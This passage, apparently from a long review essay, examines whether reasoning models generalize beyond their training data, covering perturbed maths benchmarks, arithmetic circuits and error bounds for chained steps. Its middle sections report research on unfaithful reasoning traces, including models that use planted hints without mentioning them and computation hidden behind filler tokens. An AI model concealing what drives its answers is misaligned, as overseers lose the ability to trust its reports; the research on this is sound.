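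Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9B's answers. It was 98.9% correct on the original questions and 98.3% correct on the new ones. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would explain a little over two points of Gemma2-9B's eight-point drop. Długosz and colleagues likewise found that large numbers had little or no effect on this model and on Mathstral-7B, a small model for mathematics. The only explanation they could offer for the drop in these two was that the models repeat learned patterns.

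*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) avoids the issue of difficulty by changing only how the problem appears on the page and not the mathematics.

### The small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses had a far larger effect, and Ivanova and colleagues agree that it was significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, though five of Sunday's are small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause often made no difference, although a few weaker models improved a good deal.

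One objection is that people who set problems rarely mention a detail for no reason, so a pupil might well conclude that the small kiwis don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote new ones. On all 945 problems, the drop in accuracy was similar to the one Apple had reported. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses a reasonable solver might take into account, and excluding the problems with those clauses left 117. On these, the drop was between zero and two points for all three models, too small to distinguish from chance.

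In one retained clause, some boys are siblings of some girls, which doesn't change any count. In one of the rejected clauses, three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes the score.

The GPT-4o result is the most informative because Apple had reported a 32-point drop for the same model. If GPT-4o turned every number into an operation, it should have made errors on the siblings too. But a language model judged which clauses were clearly irrelevant, so the test may have kept only clauses that language models easily ignore. Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The drop was still indistinguishable from zero, though human judges would be more convincing.

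Ambiguity also can't excuse every mistake Apple recorded. In another problem, Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper at current prices, and the text adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. The question is what Liam should pay now, so this is a plain error. The critics' explanation that the model associates a percentage with multiplication is reasonable.

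### Newer models and harder searches

In October 2026, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* still cited the finding that new names and numbers significantly reduce performance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that Apple's original GSM-Symbolic findings no longer describe the strongest models. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), the model handled school arithmetic reliably with an ordinary reasoning trace. Writing a program no longer helped and made the model less robust, because a computer will run a program even if it is based on a misreading of the problem.

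An average over random versions can hide versions on which a model nearly always fails. Mondorf and colleagues searched for such versions. They recorded a model's internal activity while it gave correct answers to a template, then measured how far its activity on another version departed from that. The larger the departure, the more likely the answer was to be wrong. Their program changed one blank at a time, kept the 16 versions with the largest departures, and repeated this 15 times.

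Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower on the versions this search explored than on the original problems, and 9.7% lower on random versions. For the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. The most robust model, Llama-3.1-70B, lost only 2.3% over the whole search but solved fewer than half of the hardest 5% of versions. A search for failures is bound to find some, so these figures don't measure how often a user would meet one. They do show that a model can have blind spots within a type of problem it usually solves, which counts against the claim that it has a general method. None of the models in the study had undergone the long reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

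The same study is also evidence on whether each such weakness needs a separate fix, as Zhao and colleagues argued from their letter puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on difficult versions of some templates and tested it on other templates. Its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 83.0%, but only to 72.9% when it was trained on the easiest third of its failures. Training on some word problems improved performance on others, as the soft-boundary view predicts, though all of them were school arithmetic.

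*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (November 2026) looks at single problems that a model always solves. It calls the success on a problem robust if no kind of rewriting lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, and spurious if at least one lowers it by 25 or more. The kinds include rewording, new names, a new setting, a distracting detail and typing errors. This is the right question to study, but chance can easily distort the results. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving every version of a problem and gets eight attempts at each. It has a 43% chance of solving the original all eight times. If it does, there is a 76% chance that it will fail at least twice on at least one of seven rewritten versions. Two failures in eight are a 25-point drop, so its success would count as spurious even though the rewriting had no effect. Many more attempts per version would solve this.

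### Common and rare tasks

School problems weren't designed to compare common with rare material, so they can't show directly whether frequency in the training data matters. McCoy and colleagues designed such a comparison in their 2023 paper *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that models trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

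One of their tasks was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, the same operation as in DataAlchemy. GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Models also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones that require the same work. For example, a shift of 13 places is often used to hide spoilers online, while a shift of 2 is less familiar. Similarly, multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no common use.

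Neither larger numbers nor ambiguous wording explains these gaps, so they are better evidence for the influence of training data than GSM-Symbolic is. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...* (2024), found that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tests but showed the same pattern, so reinforcement learning had weakened the effect of frequency without removing it.

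The effects of the two kinds of frequency should be interpreted differently. A preference for likely sentences can be a sensible use of knowledge. Someone who has decoded most of a smudged message and must choose between "the cat sat" and "the cot sat" will choose the first, and will be right more often as a result. This solver has a procedure but applies it imperfectly, and fills the gaps with what usually follows. The difference between shifts of 13 and 2 is harder to explain this way, since a solver with a general method for shifting letters should find 2 no harder than 13. It suggests that GPT-4 had learned the common case separately. However, neither result implies a hard boundary, and both fit the soft-boundary view, in which accuracy declines as cases become rarer.

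Wu and colleagues went further in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, also from 2023, and altered the rules of familiar tasks. They asked models to add in base 9, to follow a version of the Python programming language that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and to judge chess positions in which knights and bishops had swapped places. In ordinary arithmetic, 46 + 25 is 71. In base 9 it is 72, because the method is the same except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

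GPT-4 did better than chance on many of these tasks but much worse than on the ordinary versions. This suggests that it was not just reciting, but also that it had not fully separated the method of addition from the habit of carrying at ten. Most people would also slow down and make mistakes in base 9, though with a pencil and enough time they could check each column. A reasoning trace gives a model a similar way to check its work, so GPT-4's difficulties are weak evidence of how a current reasoning model would do.

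### When the old method no longer works

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, distinguish two kinds of small change. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American school competition problems, and had mathematically trained doctoral students write two new versions of each. In the simple version, the original method still works. In the hard version, an equally small edit makes the method fail. These are the scores of some of the 18 models:

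| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Simple changes barely affected the three top reasoning models. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialized in mathematics, is an example of real memorization. After a simple change, its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the published training portion of MATH but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test portion.

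Huang and colleagues deliberately made the hard versions more difficult than the originals, so the drop in every model's score proves nothing by itself. The wrong answers are more informative. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are picked in order, and the task is to find the probability that the second sits next to both the first and the third. There are ten choices for the second person and two ways to place the neighbours, out of 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In about a third of its failures, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

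Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's to memorization of this kind. If that share held for all its errors on the hard versions, o1-mini would make such mistakes on about 9% of the problems. The sample is small, and it takes judgement to tell whether a model misapplied an old method or misread the question. But these are the errors the coverage thesis predicts, and they appeared in a model that simple changes didn't affect. Further evidence came from showing models the original problem with its solution. This helped with some hard versions but misled the models on others, so most gained less than five points overall.

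The critics' premise is that accuracy falls even when a change makes the problem no harder. This is partly true of small models from 2023 and 2024. The reasoning models in these tests lost at most a few points when the old method still worked, and the newer models lost at most two points when an added detail was clearly irrelevant. Drops this small can't support a conclusion about all of a model's reasoning. The critics' better evidence now comes from rare versions of a task and from problems that resemble a familiar one but need a different method.

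### The same question twice

A model may also change its answer when the question stays the same. Fodor cites a finding that ChatGPT's answers to various questions changed between 20% and 40% of the time after slight rewording, and adds that ChatGPT also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question again. This inconsistency makes the effect of rewording hard to judge. If a model gives a different answer to an identical question 15% of the time, then a 20% rate of change after rewording is weak evidence that the rewording mattered.

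*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) examined this problem for reasoning models. Scores on popular mathematics tests varied considerably with the random seed, the temperature, the prompt format and even the hardware and software that ran the model. Many published gains from reinforcement learning shrank once the researchers tested everything under the same conditions. Scores vary this much partly because the tests are small. The AIME has 30 questions a year across its two papers, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 9 points.

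Such instability is evidence about measurement more than about coverage. A new seed changes neither the question nor the training data, so it can't make the problem less familiar. Answers to unfamiliar problems might be less stable than answers to familiar ones, but showing this would require comparing the two. Mirzadeh and colleagues avoided most of this instability by having the models always pick the most probable token, although this wasn't possible with OpenAI's o1 models.

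### Results that would count for each side

A decisive test would give current reasoning models original and altered problems that human judges had matched for difficulty and checked for ambiguity. It would need many problems, because at 95% accuracy a two-point drop reaches twice its standard error only with about 950 of each kind. Each model should answer every problem several times, so that researchers can subtract the variation in its answers when the problem stays the same. They should also vary the strength of the alteration. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) points out that most tests apply a change at only one strength, so they measure a single drop in accuracy instead of a curve.

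A steep fall in accuracy under these conditions would support the coverage thesis, especially if accuracy tracked how often each version appears in a model's published training data. If a reasoning model reliably decoded text shifted by 13 letters but almost never text shifted by 12, even with the alphabet written out in the prompt, the gap would be hard to explain in any other way. If accuracy differed by only a point or two between common and rare versions, the critics would have to give up this part of their argument, at least for tasks of that kind.

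For changes that break the old method, researchers could write a second set of problems that need the same new method and are just as hard but don't resemble any well-known problem. A model that does worse on the altered problems than on the new ones is following the familiar pattern even though it no longer works. Equal scores on both sets would mean that models did worse on the hard versions in *MATH-Perturb* only because those problems were harder.

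## What unfaithful reasoning traces show

A reasoning trace is unfaithful when it leaves out or misreports what produced the answer. Critics of reasoning models treat such traces as further evidence that the models only reproduce patterns from their training data. In DataAlchemy, small models sometimes wrote correct steps before a wrong answer, or wrong steps before a correct one. But a misleading account of a computation doesn't show that the computation is limited, so unfaithful traces don't support the coverage thesis without a further argument.

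### Hints that models use without mentioning them

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether traces reveal a known influence on the answer. According to *Unreliable narrators*, an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, the researchers slipped small hints into the prompts. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. Typical hints in such tests are a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or made-up metadata that lists the answer. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), the rate at which models revealed the hints they had relied on was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings.

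When a model uses a hint from the prompt without mentioning it, its reasoning trace is incomplete. This is hardly evidence about whether the training data covered the problem, because a model that copies an answer from the prompt is neither retrieving it from training data nor working it out.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful. The researchers used causal mediation analysis to estimate how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the trace, and found a significant effect even for traces that never mentioned the hint. They also found that a model was more likely to mention the hint at least once when it made more attempts, and took this as a sign that the hint shaped every trace. That is weaker evidence, because anything with a 20% chance of happening per attempt has an 89% chance of happening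 at least once in ten attempts.

The hints were also so simple that models didn't need a trace to use them. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this by asking models what answer a clue pointed to, without letting them reason in writing. All three Anthropic hints that METR copied were trivial for every model it tested. METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email describes a donkey that eats 3 inches of an 11-inch piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply explains that the answer is the original length plus 4, which makes 15. The questions were mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

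Under METR's relaxed test, a trace was faithful if the model acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Of 21,272 traces for clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, only three plausibly failed. The models did much worse on a stricter test that required them to acknowledge the clue. A model could pass the relaxed test by doing the sums correctly while attributing the numbers to a dream. In these traces, the models therefore reported their calculations much more reliably than they reported where the numbers came from.

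METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get this many cases, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many clues more than 85% of the time. It also kept only clues that the model could solve at least 95% of the time with a trace, so the result covers short puzzles well within the models' ability. The result still weakens the critics' use of the hint experiments. The coverage thesis is mainly about problems that take many steps, where a model is most likely to need its trace.

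### Steps that make little difference

A trace may also contain steps that the model doesn't use. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley unrelated to DataAlchemy, gave each step a score:

TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N is how much the model's confidence in its final answer changes when the researchers slightly alter the numbers in that step. S is the same change when they have also altered all the earlier steps. The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, which means that altering it changes the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point, averaged over the two conditions. On the MATH competition problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's traces, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Many were intermediate calculations, and some were checks of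 earlier work.

These figures probably overstate how much of a trace is useless, because the researchers ask for the final answer immediately after the step they are testing. For example, the trace for 7 × 26 begins with 7 × 2 = 14. A model that needs the trace can't yet give 182 with any confidence, whether that line is right or altered, so the line will score close to zero even though the next line, 10 × 14 = 140, depends on it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal paths. They also found that later steps tend to score higher, as one would expect if early steps matter mainly through later ones.

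The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and found that the models still gave mostly correct answers. This test has the same weakness, since a model that sees 140 + 42 = 182 at the end of a trace doesn't need the lines that produced 140 and 42. A training experiment gives better evidence. After fine-tuning on 300 shortened traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B wrote an average of 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of about 33%, to 67% of the original length.) At least a third of the original text was dispensable, but this doesn't show whether the remaining steps followed a general method.

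In a further experiment, the models ignored a correct check in their own trace and gave a wrong answer based on earlier errors. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity during the check towards the pattern typical of high-scoring steps. With the best setting, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers. In those cases, the model was able to use the check but hadn't done so.

### Traces from the wrong maze

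Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the problem. The researchers, most of them from Kambhampati's group, built models with about 380 million weights and trained them from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard search program called A* solved each maze first, and its log served as the trace. At each point, A* explores the cell n with the lowest value of

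f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Every line of the log records a cell that A* has explored or has added to its list of candidates, so software can check whether a model's trace is valid.

The researchers trained some models on shuffled logs, pairing each maze and its correct route with the log of an unrelated maze. They trained other models on routes alone. Each training set had 500,000 mazes of one type. Wilson mazes have no loops, Drunkard mazes look like caves, and the third type has walls scattered at random.

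| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct on Wilson | Correct on Drunkard | Correct on random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid trace, yet they did better than the models trained on correct logs in every column of this table. Valmeekam and colleagues stress the swapped-log models' advantage on unfamiliar mazes, such as 95.4% against 62.1% on Drunkard mazes. But the same model also scored much higher on the type of maze it had trained on, so it may have learned the task better without generalizing better.

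Reinforcement learning improved accuracy without improving the traces. The model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls rose from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on that type of maze, while the share of its correct routes with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The validity test is strict, since one illegal entry invalidates a trace that may run to thousands of tokens, and a model can make such a mistake and still find a correct route. But strictness can't explain the swapped models' invalid traces, which described entirely different mazes.

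It is unclear what helped the models. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only some of the logs, then recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%. The researchers suggest that models benefit more from a consistent format than from meaningful content. The extra tokens may also have let the models do more computation.

The same study does contain evidence for the coverage thesis, but in the models' accuracy rather than their traces. Models trained on Wilson mazes failed almost completely on random walls. Another model, trained on mazes whose logs ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those with logs of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those with logs of 4,000 to 4,500. The strongest evidence is that a model trained on complex mazes failed on grids with no walls around the start and goal, often writing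 until it ran out of space. Difficulty can't explain that failure, because these are the easiest possible mazes.

### The argument against "thinking" traces

Kambhampati and colleagues make these maze experiments central to their position paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They argue that calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking" is wishful and poorly supported, creates false confidence and leads researchers into fruitless work. For example, a person's "aha" may mark a sudden change of mind, but they argue that after a model writes the word, its next round of computation differs only in having one more token as input.

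In one study by Kambhampati and colleagues, the long traces of DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret. In another, people who saw a trace or its summary were more likely to accept the answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers therefore recommend checking answers directly and letting developers optimize traces purely for accuracy, even if the traces no longer look like language.

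The paper makes a good case that a trace shouldn't be trusted just because it sounds sensible. Its claim is narrower than its title may suggest, because it doesn't deny that traces can be meaningful, and it exempts research into how the tokens help the model. METR's results fit that position, but they also suggest that when a model needs the trace, the match between trace and computation is more than a coincidence.

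### What a wrong trace leaves open

If a trace is unfaithful, defenders of reasoning models can't use it as evidence that the model followed a general procedure. This weakens their case, since a page of plausible working is often their most persuasive evidence. But a correct answer after an unfaithful trace still has at least two possible explanations. The model may have retrieved the answer or something close to it, or it may have computed the answer in a way the trace doesn't show.

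The better explanation depends on the problem. Claude's correct answers to River Crossing after failed traces looked like retrieval, because the puzzle is well known and success seemed to depend on its name. But there are far too many possible Wilson mazes for a model to have stored their solutions, so a model that solved 83.3% of new ones must have computed something. Its trace was wrong and gave no sign of that computation, so anyone judging the model's ability from the trace would have wrongly concluded that it had none.

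*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes a model's "reasoning tokens" from the "reasoning text" that a reader sees in them. The tokens carry the state of the model's computation from one round to the next, so a trace could contain information the model needs even if its English meaning misleads the reader.

Critics can reply that unreported computation is only a possibility, and that until someone finds it, the simpler account should stand. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that describing each step before giving a solution is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution", given how language models learn. The position paper suggests that traces might instead bring a problem closer to the model's training distribution. A model that can't handle a problem as stated might write text that makes the problem resemble familiar ones, and then continue by approximate retrieval. On this account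 even a meaningless trace would help, and the model would still depend on what its training data covers.

This reply shows that unfaithful traces are compatible with the coverage thesis, but it doesn't make them evidence for the thesis. It also implies that the soft-boundary view is partly right. If a model can turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one by writing, it can solve more than its training data covers directly, and the limit depends on how far such rewriting can go.

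### Computation behind a row of dots

The clearest examples of unreported computation come from traces with no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small model to decide whether a list of digit strings contains three whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10. With twelve strings of three digits each, the model scored 100% when it could produce a row of dots before answering and 66% when it had to answer immediately. On a related task with pairs, it scored 93.6% with dots and 78.7% without them, while a model that wrote out its steps scored 95.1%.

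The dots gave the model more positions at which to compute, but it was hard to teach a model to use them. Training had to include worked solutions whose steps could all run in parallel. When later steps depended on earlier ones, the models mostly failed to learn to use the dots. There is also a theoretical reason for this. Dots let a network do more work in parallel, but unlike written steps, they don't let it carry out an ever longer chain in which each step needs the result of the last. At the time, commercial models such as GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots on ordinary tests.

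Newer models do gain from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 small systems of equations, such as one where ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and the model must find 3da − 79. The intermediate results are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Adding meaningless filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The accuracy of Kimi K2.5, which is trained to reason, rose from 31% to 46% with its normal trace suppressed.

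They then looked for the missing steps inside the models with the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal activity at any layer into the tokens it would most likely produce if it had to output from there. It revealed the intermediate values of the calculation at the filler positions. To check that the model used these values, the researchers took the internal activity at those positions from one problem and inserted it into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th among the model's most likely outputs, and the model gave that answer in 6.4% of cases. Most of the answers that changed became wrong in some other way, so the insertion did not cleanly replace one value with the other, but it shows that the hidden values affected the result.

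When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared inside the model just before the model wrote it, so the written trace corresponded to the computation for these equations. The hidden values also complicate the remark about "aha", because the internal activity at a position can hold much more than the visible token.

Hidden computation isn't necessarily general, and these chains are short and use ordinary arithmetic. On another task, DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present at the filler positions but their sum was not. The model had usually failed at the addition rather than the recall, which is the kind of weakness a sceptic would expect.

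### Two accounts of how models add

A trace isn't enough to tell whether a model uses a general procedure, so researchers have looked for one in the network itself, mostly by studying simple arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama3-8B and three other models solved problems like 226 − 68. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180 or an even first number. Each made the answers that fitted its pattern slightly more likely, and together they made 158 the most likely answer.

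The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this sort. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. They conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. In one model, the same mechanism was already at work early in training.

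Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, nearly the same models, and found something much more like a procedure. The models represent a number a by its size together with its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each circle works like a clock face with T hours. On the ten-hour clock, adding 46 and 25 means starting at 6 and moving forward 5, which gives 1, the last digit of the answer. On the hundred-hour clock, the same method gives 71. When the researchers replaced the models' internal activity with values computed from this formula, they preserved most of the information that the models used for addition. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they say the clock may be one of several methods the models use. The evidence for the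 clock was weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

These accounts partly overlap. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 1 counts as a narrow rule in the first account and as a reading of the ten-hour clock in the second. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The accounts differ on rules such as the one for results between 150 and 180, which are useless outside their range, whereas a clock works for any number the model can place on it.

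Neither study tested sums that were missing from the training data. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and web text probably contains most of them. GPT-J also represents numbers from 100 upwards differently, so its clock may not work unchanged on larger ones. The circuits are evidence against the idea that models simply look up stored sums, but they don't show a procedure that works beyond familiar numbers. Both studies also examined models that answered in a single step, without writing out their reasoning. A reasoning model can add two very long numbers column by column, using its internal circuits only for small sums, and its success then depends on whether it combines those sums correctly.

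## Whether models combine known steps in new ways

A reasoning model's training data contains the small sums in a long addition, but almost certainly not the order in which the model has to combine them. Most long problems are like this. If a puzzle has 20 operations and each problem applies six in a row, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible chains. With ten in a row, there are about 10 trillion. Covering them all would also require applying each chain to many different inputs. No training set does this, but a few thousand examples would cover the 20 operations many times over.

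A third possibility is that a model must have seen each pair of neighbouring operations, which is less than whole chains but more than single steps. There are 400 such pairs, and a chain of six operations contains five of them, so 80 well-chosen chains could include every pair. A model that needed only the pairs could then solve all 64 million chains after training on those 80, or one in 800,000.

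### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar problem

A reasoning trace can help because each step may be familiar even when the whole chain is not. Liang and colleagues turn this idea into a bound on the error for an unseen chain of T steps:

R(chain) ≤ (B·k / ln 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

R₁ to R_T are the model's expected errors on the single steps, k is the number of tokens in each step, and B is the largest possible error. The proof uses the fact that if a model always writes its most probable token and that token is wrong, it gave the right token a probability of at most one half. Each wrong step therefore adds at least a fixed amount to the measured error, so a model with a very small measured error must rarely get steps wrong. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the chain is at most the sum of the chances for each step. If each step goes wrong once in 1,000 problems, a chain of six goes wrong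 at most six times in 1,000.

The new bound is more informative than the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, which allows total failure whenever the test chains are absent from training. It stays small for such chains if the model has learned the steps well. It assumes that the text in front of the model at each step contains everything the next step requires, and that the training examples for each step come from the same distribution as the intermediate results the chain will produce. When those distributions differ, Liang and colleagues add a term for each step that measures the mismatch. In their theory, then, it still matters what the training data covers, but it needs to cover the individual steps rather than whole chains. Their theorem doesn't conflict with DataAlchemy's 0.01% on unseen combinations, because that model had never seen a rotation follow a rotation, so the second step of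 the test was unfamiliar.

Zhang and colleagues, whose example was 7 × 26, define "reasoning risk" as the model's average error after K steps. The definition applies even when the test problems have nothing in common with the training problems. They split the risk into two parts. The first is the error the model would make on the last question if all its earlier steps were right. For 7 × 26, the last question is 140 + 42, an ordinary addition, so this part is small, which is the benefit of a trace. The second part is the drawback of a trace, and it arises when an earlier mistake leads the model to a different last question, such as 130 + 42.

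How fast the cost grows depends on two numbers. One, φ, limits how strongly a change in a question can alter the model's answer, and the other, δ, limits how strongly changes in earlier questions and answers can alter the next question. Except when φ is below 1 and δ above it, the cost is proportional to

(1 − (φδ)^(K−1)) / (1 − φδ)

or to K − 1 when φδ is exactly 1. For eleven steps, this factor is about 2 if φδ is 0.5, 10 if it is 1, and 1,023 if it is 2. Errors can therefore fade, add up or explode, depending on the task and the model. The analysis takes the method of dividing up the problem as given, though. For a truly new problem, finding a useful way to divide it is often the hard part.

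### When the examples fit several rules

Training on correct steps doesn't guarantee that a model learns the right steps. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (Yin, Banerjee and Singh, 2025) shows this with the parity problem. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of the entries at certain positions. The model has to discover which positions those are. The reasoning steps multiply the relevant entries in pairs, then multiply those results in pairs, and so on. Earlier work had shown that when the training inputs are random, a model can learn the problem efficiently with these steps but not without them.

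Yin and colleagues then made the relevant entries all equal in some of the training examples. This shows which positions matter, and a one-layer model without a trace learns the problem easily from such data. But for a model trained on traces, any amount of this imbalance makes learning worse, and training always fails if the relevant entries are always equal. Suppose the first step should multiply positions 2 and 3. If positions 2, 3, 5 and 7 always hold the same value, multiplying positions 2 and 5 gives the same result, so the examples don't show which pair is correct. The model can fit them all and still give wrong answers on ordinary inputs.

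The same theorem shows that a few mistakes in the training traces can make training fail. With 64 relevant positions there are 63 steps, and training fails even if just one step has wrong values in half the examples, so that less than 1% of all the step values are wrong. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one problem and one way of dividing it. Their proof also concerns a one-layer network after a single update of its weights, so we can infer little about large models from the exact thresholds. The ambiguity also arises in other settings, including DataAlchemy's small model.

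### Shortcuts in a visible trace

A long trace contains a lot of text that is irrelevant to the current step, and some of it may happen to predict the right answer during training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding that text helps. Their problems were nested expressions in which only the last digit of each result is kept, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. They trained two copies of a six-layer network on the same worked solutions. One copy had the whole trace in its context at every step. The other, which they call a recursive model, opened a fresh context for each subtask, such as square(4), and passed only the answer back.

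On problems like those in training, both were nearly perfect. They came apart on traces longer than the training limit of 595 tokens:

| Trace length compared with the limit | Whole trace visible | Subtasks isolated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 times | 6.2% | 95.7% |
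| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Since the answers are single digits, guessing would score about 10%, so the first model had nothing left at twice the familiar length.

The first model could represent the right rule. Yang and colleagues prove that a network that sees the whole trace can imitate the recursive one with only a modest increase in size. But training tends to favour the simplest rule that fits the examples. Suppose a model must recognize strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and training includes only strings of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only these two strings fits the training data perfectly and may well be simpler than a rule that counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

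To test whether models learn such shortcuts, the researchers planted some in the training data. In one experiment, an intermediate value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. When the researchers broke that link in the test, the model given the whole trace got 7.0% of the answers right and copied the intermediate value in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model, which wasn't given that value, got 87.3% right. Across six shortcuts, accuracy was 0.3% to 14.7% with the whole trace visible and 86.0% to 99.7% with isolated subtasks. Real training data rarely contain such perfect false clues. The length experiment had no planted shortcut and still produced a gap of up to 89 points, although it can't show that shortcuts were the cause.

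Both copies learned from the same worked solutions, so the solutions alone didn't determine how long a problem each could solve. A proponent of the coverage thesis can fairly reply that the longer problems were not really unfamiliar to the recursive model, since most of their subtasks had appeared in training. The guarantee that Yang and colleagues prove covers only subtasks that appeared in training. In the longest group, where some subtasks were longer than any in training, the recursive model's accuracy fell too.

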